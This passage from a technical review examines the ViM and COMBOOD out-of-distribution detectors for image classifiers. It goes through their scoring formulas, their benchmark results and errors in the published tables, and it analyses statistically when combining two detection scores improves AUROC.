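A change in the features affects neither term if it lies in the principal subspace and *W* maps it to zero. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, *W* maps at least 502 of the 512 feature dimensions to zero. If *m* is 256, the principal subspace must share at least 246 dimensions with them, and an image could be unusual in any of those 246 without changing its ViM score. If *m* is 10, there need not be any overlap. Wang and colleagues call the number of classes a natural choice for *m*, and avoiding this overlap is a reason to take the suggestion seriously for networks with few classes.

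ViM can also rate an image as familiar because its feature is close to zero. Over the training images, the sum *αr* − log *S* averages slightly below zero if the classifier is confident, because log *S* is then just above the highest logit. If an image gives a feature of all zeros in a network with 1,000 classes and no biases, the residual and all logits are zero and log *S* is log 1,000, so the sum is −6.9. ViM therefore rates this image as more familiar than the average training image, whereas its MSP score of 0.999 marks it as unfamiliar.

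This may contribute to a failure that Bitterwolf and colleagues found with their simple synthetic images. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, ViM on a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1K accepted every plain black, white and grey image, while MSP accepted none. ViM also accepted every white image with a pre-trained ViT. ViM, the Mahalanobis distance and the relative Mahalanobis distance each failed several of the 17 synthetic tests on at least 21 of 26 networks.

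### The 2022 experiments

Wang and colleagues used ImageNet-1K as the known classes and tested on four OOD datasets. They built OpenImage-O for the paper and took iNaturalist from earlier work. Texture is the Textures dataset without four categories that overlap with ImageNet classes, which leaves 5,160 images. ImageNet-O has 2,000 images that another group selected to be hard.

The ViM paper compares ViM with eight post-hoc baselines. Four are MSP, energy, the Mahalanobis distance and the residual alone. ODIN and MaxLogit use the classifier's output, and MaxLogit's score is the highest logit. KL Matching compares the softmax output with the average softmax output for each class, and ReAct clips unusually large feature values before computing the energy score.

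On BiT, ViM had an average AUROC of 90.91%, compared with 86.62% for the Mahalanobis distance, the best single baseline. ViM also had the lowest average FPR95 (with ID as the positive class), at 41.5% compared with 53.3% for the Mahalanobis distance.

| OOD dataset (BiT, AUROC in %) | Energy | Residual | Best baseline on this dataset | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 84.77 | 80.58 | 88.96 (KL Matching) | 91.54 |
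| Texture | 81.09 | 97.66 | 97.66 (Residual) | 98.92 |
| iNaturalist | 84.47 | 76.76 | 92.95 (KL Matching) | 89.30 |
| ImageNet-O | 63.59 | 81.57 | 81.57 (Residual) | 83.87 |
| Average | 78.48 | 84.14 | 90.29 | 90.91 |

ViM beat every baseline on three datasets and lost to KL Matching on iNaturalist by 3.7 points. Picking the best baseline separately for each dataset gives an average of about 90.3%, only 0.6 points below ViM. Much of ViM's 4.3-point lead over the Mahalanobis distance therefore comes from consistency across datasets. KL Matching does well on iNaturalist and badly on ImageNet-O, the residual does the reverse, and ViM does fairly well on both. This consistency is useful because nobody can pick the best baseline without knowing which out-of-distribution images will arrive.

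The comparison with ViM's own two parts, energy and the residual, is better evidence that merging helped. ViM beat both on all four datasets. Its gain over the better part was 6.8 points on OpenImage-O and 4.8 on iNaturalist, where the two parts were within eight points of each other. The gain was only 1.3 points on Texture and 2.3 on ImageNet-O, where the residual was far ahead and energy had little to add.

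BiT was also the most favourable of the six networks in the paper.

| Network | Pre-trained on ImageNet-21K | Best single baseline (average AUROC in %) | ViM | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | no | 86.62 (Mahalanobis) | 90.91 | 4.29 |
| RepVGG | no | 86.07 (Mahalanobis) | 87.81 | 1.74 |
| Swin | yes | 92.88 (Residual) | 94.11 | 1.23 |
| ResNet-50d | no | 88.33 (Mahalanobis) | 89.22 | 0.89 |
| DeiT | no | 85.03 (Mahalanobis) | 85.25 | 0.22 |
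| ViT-B/16 | yes | 96.02 (Mahalanobis) | 96.23 | 0.21 |

ViM came first on every network, which supports the claim that it is robust. But the lead on the other five ranged from 0.2 to 1.7 points. On ViT-B/16, ViM was ahead of the Mahalanobis distance on OpenImage-O and Texture and behind it on iNaturalist and ImageNet-O. On DeiT, ViM's average FPR95 was 70.0%, worse than the 66.4% of plain MSP. (The paper's detailed results give ViM an AUROC of 95.30% for DeiT on ImageNet-O. This must be a misprint for 75.30%, the only value that fits the stated average.)

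The closest competitor on five of the six networks was the plain Mahalanobis distance, so a lead of 0.2 points over it is weak evidence of how ViM compares with Mahalanobis++.

Wang and colleagues also stress ViM's speed. With the features already computed, scoring OpenImage-O on a CPU took 1.5 seconds with ViM and 2,135 seconds with the Mahalanobis distance. Some of this gap probably comes from the implementation, since rescaling each feature only once makes the Mahalanobis distance much faster to compute.

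### OpenImage-O and the other test sets

OpenImage-O was meant to correct two faults in earlier test sets for ImageNet. First, they were labelled by category, and a test set that takes every image with a certain tag can include known classes by accident. For example, the texture "bubbly" overlaps with the ImageNet class "bubble". Second, their coverage was narrow. A detector can do well on a dataset with a single theme, such as textures, by exploiting something peculiar to that theme, a weakness Wang and colleagues call hackability.

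They started from the 125,436 test images of OpenImages, a collection of Flickr photographs gathered without a predefined list of classes. For each image, a classifier selected the ten most likely ImageNet classes, and human labellers saw the image beside similar examples from those classes. At least two labellers judged each image independently, and only images they agreed were OOD entered the dataset. Bitterwolf and colleagues later found objects from ImageNet classes in 4.9% of the images. The labelling procedure may account for some of these, because it can miss an object whose class is not among the ten selected.

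The paper measures hackability as the gap between the best and the average AUROC of the nine detectors on BiT. The gap was 5.6 points on OpenImage-O, 6.1 on iNaturalist, 10.5 on Texture and 14.4 on ImageNet-O. A large gap can have causes other than hackability, and ImageNet-O has an obvious one.

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-O from images outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes, keeping those to which a ResNet-50 assigned a known class with high confidence. They then selected clear pictures by hand. In effect, they removed the images that MSP would have caught, at least with that network, but did not select against large residuals. On BiT, the baselines that use only logits or softmax probabilities scored between 57% and 66% on ImageNet-O, and the residual scored 82%. The selection explains part of that difference and part of ViM's lead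 over the logit-based scores.

Hendrycks and colleagues also advise against testing on ImageNet-O with networks trained on the full ImageNet collection, because its images come from that collection, which makes the task trivial. ViT-B/16 and Swin were both pre-trained on the full collection. Their MSP baselines reached 82% and 79% on ImageNet-O, while the other four networks scored between 56% and 64%. The high averages for ViT-B/16 and Swin are therefore partly due to earlier training on classes that count as unknown in the test.

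Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 images from the version of Texture without the four overlapping categories and still found a known object in 20.0% of them. If that share holds for the whole dataset, ViM's AUROC of 98.9% on BiT requires an AUROC of at least 94.6% on the images with known objects, even if ViM ranks all the others perfectly. By the same calculation as for SSB-hard, a detector that responded only to unknown classes would then score about 90%, so ViM's higher score must come partly from how the pictures look.

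### Changing *α*, *m* and the norm

Wang and colleagues tested their choice of *α* by multiplying it by a range of factors on BiT and ViT-B/16. Larger factors give the residual more weight relative to the logits. Some factors improved the results on some datasets, but hardly any improved all four, and the original value did best overall. This is useful because the rule for *α* needs no OOD images, which are usually unavailable before deployment.

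Results on audio-visual data were consistent with this. *Extremely Simple Out-of-distribution Detection for Audio-visual Generalized Zero-shot Learning* (2025) sums the same two terms, energy and residual, but with a weight that the user chooses. On three video datasets, the sum had a higher AUROC than either term alone, and the AUROC was highest when the weight balanced the two.

The dimension of the principal subspace, *m*, mattered less. Changing it over a wide range had little effect on performance with BiT and ViT-B/16. For networks with fewer feature dimensions than classes, Wang and colleagues recommend setting *m* between one third and two thirds of the feature dimension. In the audio-visual experiments, the best values were 64, 256 and 256, and performance changed fairly little around them. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025), which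 uses a residual space in a different detector, also found that the dimension of that space had little effect with two DenseNets for CIFAR.

None of these tests changes how ViM measures the residual's size. ViM uses the norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared components, so the directions with the most leftover variation dominate. Suppose known images vary with standard deviations of 2 and 0.2 in the residual's two directions. An offset of 1 in the second direction is five standard deviations, but it raises a norm of 2 only to 2.24, which is well within the normal range.

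*MaRS* (2026) found this kind of imbalance in medical images. With the MIDOG dataset as ID, fewer than a third of the residual directions contained over 90% of the residual variance. The OOD images, from the FNAC2019 dataset, stood out more in the remaining directions, where the ratio of their deviation to that of the ID images was on average 1.64 times as large as in the high-variance directions. On this data, a Mahalanobis distance within the residual space worked better than the plain norm.

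### Small residuals

Wang and colleagues name two limitations of ViM. As a post-hoc detector, it depends on the features of the network it is given, and it gains less on datasets whose images have small residuals. On BiT, the mean residual was 4.65 for iNaturalist, 5.04 for OpenImage-O, 5.16 for ImageNet-O and 8.16 for Texture. ViM did worse than a baseline only on iNaturalist, and Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the small residual is the reason.

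The hypothesis fits how the score works, since a residual close to that of known images adds almost nothing to the energy score. But the four means are weak evidence for it. ViM beat every baseline on OpenImage-O by at least 2.6 points, even though the mean residual there is only 8% larger than on iNaturalist. ViM also improved on energy by 4.8 points on iNaturalist, so the residual helped there too. The other baselines were also stronger on iNaturalist, with KL Matching at 93.0% and ReAct at 91.5%.

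The problem also depends on the network. iNaturalist's plant photographs had small residuals in BiT's features, but with ViT-B/16 and Swin, the residual alone worked better on iNaturalist than on any other dataset, with AUROCs of 98.6% and 98.9%.

The limitation could be more serious for near-OOD images, because an image that resembles a known class may well have both high logits and an ordinary residual, like the second image in the worked example. The 2022 experiments hardly test this, because three of their four datasets count as far-OOD in OpenOOD v1.5 and the fourth, ImageNet-O, is in neither the near-OOD nor the far-OOD group. Zhang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 72.1% for ViM with a ResNet-50 on that benchmark's near-OOD datasets for ImageNet-1K, compared with 76.0% for MSP.

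## COMBOOD: nearest-neighbour distance plus Mahalanobis distance

COMBOOD adds two distances between an image and the training data, and does not use the logits. Rajasekaran and colleagues argue that the Mahalanobis distance works well on far-OOD images but not on near-OOD ones, and that adding a nearest-neighbour distance makes the detector accurate on both. They call the detector semiparametric because the Mahalanobis distance is parametric and the nearest-neighbour distance is not. Although they posted the preprint only in February 2026, their paper appeared at the SIAM International Conference on Data Mining in 2024, so the newest competing method in its tables is the nearest-neighbour score of 2022, called KNN below.

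### The two inputs

The nearest-neighbour part is the kNN score: the distance *r* from the normalised feature *z* to its nearest neighbours among the training features.

The Mahalanobis part also uses earlier layers. An activation layer applies a simple function to each number it receives. The most common such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. COMBOOD records the largest and smallest numbers entering each activation layer, across all channels and positions. A ResNet-18 applies ReLU 17 times, so this gives 34 numbers per image, regardless of image size.

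These extreme values come from *XOOD* (Berglind, Das and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper that shares four authors with COMBOOD. Berglind and colleagues plotted the values for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. In each activation layer, the values for ID images formed a single peak, and OOD images could fall on either side of it. An unusually weak response can therefore be as suspicious as an unusually strong one, and distance from the mean captures both. XOOD first makes the distribution of each value more symmetric, then rescales it to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It does not use class labels. Berglind and colleagues also tried other summaries of each layer, such as the share of positive numbers and several norms, but none improved detection.

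The extreme values worked much better on far-OOD data than on near-OOD data. With the ResNet-34 for CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis version of XOOD had an AUROC of 99.7% on SVHN's house numbers but only 80.1% on CIFAR-100, where the MSP baseline had 86.4%. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the unknown, it had 63.9%, against 77.1% for MSP. With a DenseNet, its AUROC on this pair was only 43.1%, which means that, given one known and one unknown image, it rated the unknown one as more familiar more often than not.

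Berglind and colleagues reply that this failure is not necessarily bad, because CIFAR-10 has trucks and dogs while CIFAR-100 has pickup trucks and wolves, and a network that rejected all of these would generalise poorly. This is a fair point about pickup trucks, but wolves and dogs are different classes, and near-OOD detection is about telling such similar classes apart. Some of XOOD's best results, 99% or more on resized images from LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, are also less impressive than they look. Zhang and colleagues left such datasets out of OpenOOD v1.5 because obvious artefacts in the images make detection trivial.

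XOOD's weakness on near-OOD data explains why its authors went on to look for a second score.

### The formulas

Let *e* be the vector of rescaled extreme values for a new image, and let *μ* and *M* be the mean and covariance of these vectors over the training images. The regularised Mahalanobis distance is

*d*²(*e*) = (*e* − *μ*)ᵀ (*M* + *C*·*I*)⁻¹ (*e* − *μ*)

where *I* is the identity matrix and *C* is a constant (different from the number of classes, which had the same letter earlier). There is one mean for all classes together, so this part cannot tell whether an image is close to any particular class.

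The constant *C* keeps directions with little variation from dominating the distance. Suppose two extreme values each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Their variance is then 1.9 in the direction where they rise together and 0.1 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. The table shows how much an offset of length 1 adds to the squared distance.

| *C* | Both rise together | One rises, one falls | Ratio |
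|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 10.0 | 19 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.91 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.084 | 0.099 | 1.2 |

With *C* = 0 this is the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, and with a large *C* it ranks images almost like the Euclidean distance. XOOD uses *C* = 10, which Berglind and colleagues chose after comparing AUROCs on OOD test sets. COMBOOD uses *C* = 1, so it makes more use of the correlations.

COMBOOD then adds the two parts. With the sign set so that a larger score means "more likely OOD", and with *D* for the number of feature dimensions (*n* in the paper), the score is

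COMBOOD score = √*D* · log *r* + ½ *d*²(*e*)

The second term is, up to an additive constant, the negative logarithm of a Gaussian density with mean *μ* and covariance *M* + *C*·*I*. The constant depends on the covariance but not on the image, so dropping it doesn't change how images are ranked.

The first term resembles the logarithm of a density as well. Suppose the ball of radius *r* around a new feature just reaches its *k*-th nearest neighbour among *N* training features. The ball contains a fraction *k*/*N* of the training data, and its volume is proportional to *r* to the power *D*. Dividing the fraction by the volume gives an estimate of the density, and the negative logarithm of this estimate is *D* · log *r* plus a constant. (The exact factor is *D* − 1, because normalised features lie on a sphere.)

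A real log-density would therefore multiply log *r* by *D*, whereas COMBOOD multiplies it by √*D*. For a ResNet-18, the two factors are 512 and about 22.6. Rajasekaran and colleagues say they use no fusion weight, but √*D* acts as one because it reduces the nearest-neighbour term to less than a twentieth of what the density argument gives.

Reducing the factor from *D* to √*D* is probably useful because it puts the two terms on a similar scale. If the 34 extreme values were independent and Gaussian, ½ *d*² would vary among ID images with a standard deviation of about 2.1. A 10% increase in *r* adds 2.2 to the score with the factor √*D* but 49 with the factor *D*, so the nearest-neighbour distance would determine nearly every comparison if the factor were *D*.

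The power *D* assumes that the training features spread out in all 512 directions around each point. If they vary in only 23 directions locally, the number of neighbours grows with the 23rd power of *r*, and 23 is the right factor for a density estimate. But the number of directions depends on the network and the data, and nothing ensures that it equals √*D*.

The constant *C* also affects the balance. Dividing every distance by the same number would not have changed the ranking in XOOD, but it does in a sum. For uncorrelated extreme values, *C* = 1 halves the squared distance and *C* = 10 divides it by 11, so changing *C* from 10 to 1 makes the Mahalanobis part count 5.5 times as much.

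Adding two log-densities gives the logarithm of their joint density only if the two inputs are independent. Here they cannot be, because the same network computes both, and in a ResNet the feature *z* is an average over the output of the last activation layer. The sum therefore counts some evidence twice. This distorts the ranking when the two parts overlap for one kind of unusual image but not for another, because the first kind gets too much weight. If the two parts always agreed, the ranking would stay the same, since the sum would only double each score.

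### Results on near-OOD data

Rajasekaran and colleagues tested COMBOOD with four sets of known classes. The table gives the average near-OOD AUROC (%) for the regularised Mahalanobis score alone, KNN and the sum.

| Known classes (backbone) | Near-OOD datasets | Mahalanobis part | KNN | COMBOOD | Gain over KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18) | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | 84.77 | 90.64 | 91.13 | +0.49 |
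| CIFAR-100 (ResNet-18) | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | 70.82 | 80.18 | 78.76 | −1.42 |
| ImageNet-1K (ResNet-50) | Species, iNaturalist, OpenImage-O, ImageNet-O | 62.77 | 80.81 | 81.38 | +0.57 |
| MNIST (LeNet) | NotMNIST, FashionMNIST | 93.78 | 96.52 | 98.45 | +1.93 |

COMBOOD beat KNN on three of the four and lost on CIFAR-100, where it scored lower on both datasets. The two gains on photographs are about half a point each. When Zhang and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network three times, KNN's near-OOD AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.20 points across the runs. COMBOOD's gain of 0.49 points is larger, but not by much. The KNN figures also come from the OpenOOD benchmark, so a different choice of *k* could explain some of the difference.

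On ImageNet-1K, COMBOOD gained 2.1 points on iNaturalist, 1.3 on Species (photographs of organisms) and 0.2 on OpenImage-O, but lost 1.3 on ImageNet-O. The first release of OpenOOD groups all four datasets as near-OOD, while version 1.5 counts iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as far-OOD.

COMBOOD's largest gain, 1.9 points on MNIST, is the least relevant to detecting unknown classes that resemble known ones. MNIST contains digits, and its near-OOD datasets contain letters (NotMNIST) and clothing (FashionMNIST). Yang and colleagues, in the first OpenOOD release, classed both as near-OOD because their background style is similar to that of MNIST, although clothing does not look much like digits. COMBOOD gained 3.0 points on the clothing and 0.8 on the letters.

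The CIFAR-100 result suggests that adding a weak score to a stronger one can worsen detection, but weakness alone doesn't explain it. The Mahalanobis score was 9 points behind KNN on CIFAR-100 and 18 points behind on ImageNet-1K, yet adding it still helped on ImageNet-1K.

### Results on far-OOD data

The gains on far-OOD data were larger, except on ImageNet-1K.

| Known classes (backbone) | Far-OOD datasets | Mahalanobis part | KNN | COMBOOD | Gain over KNN |
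|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18) | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 90.50 | 92.96 | 94.64 | +1.68 |
| CIFAR-100 (ResNet-18) | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 79.47 | 82.40 | 85.86 | +3.46 |
| ImageNet-1K (ResNet-50) | Textures, MNIST | 88.18 | 98.01 | 98.44 | +0.43 |
| MNIST (LeNet) | Textures, CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet, Places365 | 99.99 | 96.66 | 99.99 | +3.33 |

For MNIST, combining the scores did not improve on the Mahalanobis part alone. For CIFAR-100, the results behind the average differed widely between datasets. COMBOOD beat KNN by 13.5 points on SVHN and 6.5 on Textures but trailed it by 4.6 on MNIST and 1.6 on Places365. The Mahalanobis part alone scored 98.8% on SVHN and 60.4% on MNIST, and in both cases COMBOOD's result lay between those of its two parts.

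The four sets of known classes give 24 pairs of known and unknown data. COMBOOD beat both KNN and the Mahalanobis part on 13 pairs, tied with the better one on two, and fell between them on nine. It was never worse than both, and as with ViM, this consistency has some value. But five of the nine in-between results come from CIFAR-100, where KNN alone would have been better on four of the six datasets.

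### The claims and the tables

Rajasekaran and colleagues say that COMBOOD outperforms KNN in most near-OOD and far-OOD scenarios. Their tables support this, since COMBOOD has the higher AUROC on 18 of the 24 pairs and in seven of the eight group averages.

They also say, incorrectly, that COMBOOD outperforms ODIN in all near-OOD and far-OOD experiments. On near-OOD data for CIFAR-100, ODIN scores 79.79% and COMBOOD 78.76%. ODIN is also ahead on five individual pairs, including iNaturalist (91.19% against 87.13%) and OpenImage-O (88.35% against 86.60%) for ImageNet-1K.

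The same claim is made about the standard Mahalanobis score, and a similar one about Gram, a detector that looks for unusual correlations between the channels of hidden layers. These two claims are harder to check because the columns for the two detectors appear to be swapped. The table below compares the CIFAR-10 figures in COMBOOD with those in the two OpenOOD releases. All are near-OOD AUROCs in percent, measured with a ResNet-18.

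| Detector | COMBOOD's table | OpenOOD, first release | OpenOOD v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 77.51 | 77.5 | 82.87 |
| Standard Mahalanobis | 58.57 | 66.5 | 84.20 |
| Gram | 66.54 | 58.6 | 58.66 |
| KNN | 90.64 | 90.5 | 90.64 |

COMBOOD's value for the Mahalanobis score matches the first release's value for Gram, and its value for Gram matches the first release's value for Mahalanobis. The values are also swapped for CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K and MNIST, in both the near and the far group. The values in the column headed "Gram" are higher than COMBOOD's on four individual dataset pairs, for example 97.17% against 77.74% when CIFAR-100 is known and MNIST is unknown. So whichever heading is right, one of the two claims fails on individual datasets, although both hold for the group averages.

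The table also mixes the two releases. Its CIFAR-10 figure for KNN comes from v1.5, but those for ODIN, the Mahalanobis score and Gram come from the first release. This makes some rivals look weaker than they were by the time COMBOOD appeared. Between the releases, ODIN gained more than 5 points and the standard Mahalanobis score gained almost 18, much more than any of COMBOOD's near-OOD gains over KNN. The comparison with KNN is unaffected, and KNN is still the strongest of the four rivals on CIFAR-10 in v1.5.

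Rajasekaran and colleagues say they focus on KNN because it performed best of all post-hoc detectors in OpenOOD on both near-OOD and far-OOD data. In the first release, KNN did have the highest near-OOD average (86.9%), but ViM scored higher on far-OOD data (93.1% against 92.4%).

In four of the CIFAR rows, the AUROC in bold is not the highest, although bold type is meant to mark the best result in each row. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, COMBOOD's 99.06% on SVHN and 95.98% on Textures are in bold, but the Mahalanobis part alone has 99.67% and 96.41%. In the other two rows, KNN's result is in bold. The Mahalanobis column's 89.76% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 must also be a misprint, because the column's average requires about 59.0%.

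The tables also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), but comparing KNN and COMBOOD by AUPR on CIFAR is probably invalid. Unlike the AUROC, the AUPR depends on which group counts as positive and on the sizes of the two groups. A detector that scores at random gets an AUPR equal to the share of positive images. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and Places365 as the unknown data, KNN and COMBOOD have similar AUROCs (91.77% and 92.27%) but very different AUPRs (97.24% and 80.46%).

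Places365 has about 35,000 images here and the CIFAR-10 test set has at most 10,000, so the AUPR on Places365 is much higher if OOD is the positive class. On Textures, which has fewer images than CIFAR-10, KNN has a lower AUPR than COMBOOD (87.26% against 97.66%). One would expect this pattern if KNN's values were computed with OOD as the positive class, as in v1.5, and COMBOOD's with ID as the positive class, as in the first release.

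### The document study

Rajasekaran and colleagues also tried COMBOOD on scanned documents with a ResNet-18. AUROC rose from 97.35% with KNN to 98.52% with COMBOOD on one test set, and from 97.78% to 98.72% on the other. These are gains of 1.2 and 0.9 points, although the researchers report an increase of 1.5 points in the text.

The test sets come from a benchmark with two new collections of documents. One contains document types outside the 16 categories that the classifier knows, and the other contains documents from different sources that belong to those categories. Only the first collection is OOD in the sense of semantic shift. A high AUROC on the second would mean that the detector rejects documents from known classes because they look different.

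In an analysis of 500 test images, KNN made 79 errors (15.8%) and COMBOOD made 39 (7.8%). Halving the errors seems a much larger improvement than the one-point gain in AUROC. Some of the difference may arise because error counts, unlike AUROC, depend on the choice of threshold.

A rough calculation shows how much the threshold could matter. Suppose the scores of known and unknown documents are normally distributed with equal spread, and the test set contains equal numbers of each type of document. With the best threshold, KNN's average AUROC of 97.6% would then give an error rate of about 8%, and COMBOOD's 98.6% would give about 6%. If these assumptions are roughly right, KNN with a well-chosen threshold would have made about 40 errors instead of 79, and COMBOOD's advantage would have been about ten errors.

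### The significance test

To test whether the improvements in AUROC over KNN were statistically significant, Rajasekaran and colleagues used McNemar's test, and they report significance on most of the benchmark datasets. McNemar's test compares the right and wrong decisions of two detectors on the same images. It ignores images that both get right or both get wrong. If *b* is the number of images that only the first detector gets right and *c* the number that only the second gets right, the test statistic is

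(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

For the document study, the error counts alone are enough to bound this statistic. COMBOOD made 40 fewer errors than KNN, so *b* and *c* differ by 40. If KNN also made all 39 of COMBOOD's errors, the two counts are 0 and 40 and the statistic is 40. If the detectors shared no errors, the counts are 39 and 79 and the statistic is 13.6. The difference in errors is therefore significant however many errors the detectors shared.

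However, error counts can differ significantly even when AUROC does not. If a single detector is run at two thresholds, and the lower one catches 20 more OOD images but wrongly flags 50 more ID images, the statistic is 30² / 70 = 12.9. This is highly significant, but the AUROC is the same in both cases because the scores are the same. Two detectors can also make equally many errors at one threshold and still have different AUROCs.

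DeLong's test is designed for comparing AUROCs on the same images. For each OOD image, one computes the share of ID images with a lower score, and for each ID image, the share of OOD images with a higher score. The mean of either set of shares is the AUROC. One does this for both detectors and takes the difference between them for every image. If these differences have standard deviations *s*ₒ over the *n*ₒ OOD images and *s*ᵢ over the *n*ᵢ ID images, the standard error of the difference in AUROC is about

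√(*s*ₒ² / *n*ₒ + *s*ᵢ² / *n*ᵢ)

With CIFAR-10 known and CIFAR-100 unknown, COMBOOD's AUROC gain over KNN was 0.35 points. With 10,000 images in each group, that gain would be significant if both standard deviations were 10 points (a standard error of 0.14 points), but not if they were 20 (a standard error of 0.28). The standard deviations depend on the individual scores, so we can't tell from the published AUROCs whether the gain is significant.

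Both tests treat the network as fixed, so neither covers the variation between training runs. A gain can be significant on one network and disappear when someone retrains the same architecture, so the detectors also need to be compared over several training runs.

### Speed and stated limitations

COMBOOD took about 5.4 milliseconds per image with a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. Rajasekaran and colleagues timed its two parts separately and recorded the slower time, so this figure assumes that the parts run at the same time.

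The Mahalanobis part adds little computing time because it has so few inputs. Berglind and colleagues measured 1.45 seconds to classify 10,000 images with a ResNet-34 for CIFAR-10. Adding XOOD's Mahalanobis score raised this to 1.99 seconds, and using an older Mahalanobis detector instead raised it to 20.25 seconds. Rajasekaran and colleagues say that COMBOOD scales linearly with feature size, but the time for an exact nearest-neighbour search also grows with the number of training images.

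The COMBOOD paper states as a limitation that its rule for combining the two parts is not data-driven. The same formula applies to every network and dataset, whether the Mahalanobis part is nearly as good as KNN or 18 points behind it. The paper plans to look for a rule that accounts for the kurtosis (tail heaviness) of the ID and OOD distributions, but the kurtosis of the OOD scores is hard to know in advance. One could instead set COMBOOD's weight from training images alone, as ViM does with *α*, by matching how much the two terms vary among known images.

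## When adding a second score helps

The same COMBOOD formula beat KNN with CIFAR-10 as the known data but lost to it with CIFAR-100. Both outcomes are possible in a model with two normally distributed scores, depending on how much weaker the second score is and how strongly the two are correlated.

### Two normal scores

Suppose two scores are jointly normal and each has a variance of 1, both on ID images and on OOD images. The mean of the first score is *d*₁ higher on OOD images than on ID images, and the mean of the second is *d*₂ higher. The first score is the better one, so *d*₁ is larger than *d*₂. Within each group of images, the two scores have a correlation of *r*. (Earlier sections used *d* and *r* for distances.)

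Consider one score with separation *d*, and draw one OOD image and one ID image at random. The difference between their scores has a mean of *d* and a variance of 2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

AUROC = Φ(*d* / √2)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. Separations of 0, 1 and 2 give AUROCs of 50%, 76% and 92%. The formula also works backwards, so one can convert a published AUROC into a separation.

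### Equal weights

The sum of the two scores has a separation of *d*₁ + *d*₂ and a variance of 1 + 1 + 2*r*. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the separation of the rescaled sum:

*d*(sum) = (*d*₁ + *d*₂) / √(2(1 + *r*))

The sum beats the better score if this is larger than *d*₁, which means

*d*₂ / *d*₁ > √(2(1 + *r*)) − 1

The last column of the table converts this condition into an AUROC, for a better score with an AUROC of 90%.

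| Correlation *r* | *d*₂/*d*₁ must exceed | Second score's AUROC must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 70.2% |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 77.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 82.6% |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 86.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 88.8% |

A fairly weak second score helps if it is independent of the first. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.9, the second has to be almost as good as the first to help.

A second score that is too weak hurts detection because it adds variation but little separation. Adding pure noise of equal variance to a score with 90% AUROC lowers the AUROC to 82%. If the noise has a weight of 0.3, the AUROC is still 89%, so a small weight limits the loss.

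*Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) adds various second scores to Mahalanobis++, always with a weight of 0.3, and counts how often FPR95 improves over 24 combinations of network and benchmark (CIFAR-10 or ImageNet-200). Adding random noise improved FPR95 in none of the combinations and made the average worse on both benchmarks. Adding the relative Mahalanobis distance improved it in 22, although that score is closely related to Mahalanobis++.

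### The best weight

Equal weights are rarely best. The first step in finding the best weights is to remove the part of the second score that the first already predicts. The remainder, the second score minus *r* times the first, is uncorrelated with the first score. Its separation is *d*₂ − *rd*₁ and its variance is 1 − *r*², so rescaling it to unit variance gives a separation of (*d*₂ − *rd*₁) / √(1 − *r*²).

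For two uncorrelated scores with unit variance, the best weights are proportional to the separations, and the squared separations then add up. The best weighted sum therefore has

*d*(best)² = *d*₁² + (*d*₂ − *rd*₁)² / (1 − *r*²) = (*d*₁² + *d*₂² − 2*rd*₁*d*₂) / (1 − *r*²)

In terms of the original scores, if the better one has a weight of 1, the other should have a weight of

*w* = (*d*₂ − *rd*₁) / (*d*₁ − *rd*₂)

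This is Fisher's linear discriminant, a method for separating two groups. Su and Liu (1993) applied it to medical tests in *Linear Combinations of Multiple Diagnostic Markers*. They note that for normally distributed markers with proportional covariance matrices, it maximises the share of sick patients detected at every false-alarm rate. Under the same conditions in OOD detection, the weight with the best AUROC also has the best FPR95.

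In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) derive the same formula for OOD scores. Their detector combines two scores from a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. They measure separation in standard deviations of the ID scores, so their proof does not assume the scores are normally distributed. But without that assumption, the weight that gives the largest separation may not give the highest AUROC.

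The best weighted sum is never worse than the better score, since the formula adds a squared term to *d*₁². It gives no gain over the first score when *d*₂ = *rd*₁, which means the second score is higher on OOD images only by the amount its correlation with the first would predict.

If *d*₂ is smaller than *rd*₁, the best weight for the second score is negative. Subtracting a score can help because it cancels variation that the two scores share, which is how the relative Mahalanobis distance improves on the plain one. A detector that allows only positive weights should leave the second score out in that case, as Javid and colleagues also show. For example, if the correlation is 0.5, a second score with less than half the first score's separation doesn't help such a detector. A second score with between 0.5 and 0.73 of the first score's separation helps only if its weight is small enough,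 and one with more than 0.73 helps even with equal weights.

### COMBOOD's near-OOD results

Rajasekaran and colleagues report near-OOD AUROCs for KNN, the Mahalanobis part and their sum, but no correlations. If the two parts have equal variance, one can infer their correlation from these AUROCs. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, KNN's 90.64% corresponds to a separation of 1.87, the Mahalanobis part's 84.77% to 1.45 and the sum's 91.13% to 1.91. The formula for the equal-weight sum then gives *r* = 0.51.

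| Known classes | *d*₁ (KNN) | *d*₂ (Mahalanobis part) | Implied *r* | Required *d*₂/*d*₁ | Actual *d*₂/*d*₁ | Change in AUROC over KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.87 | 1.45 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.78 | +0.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.20 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.65 | −1.42 |
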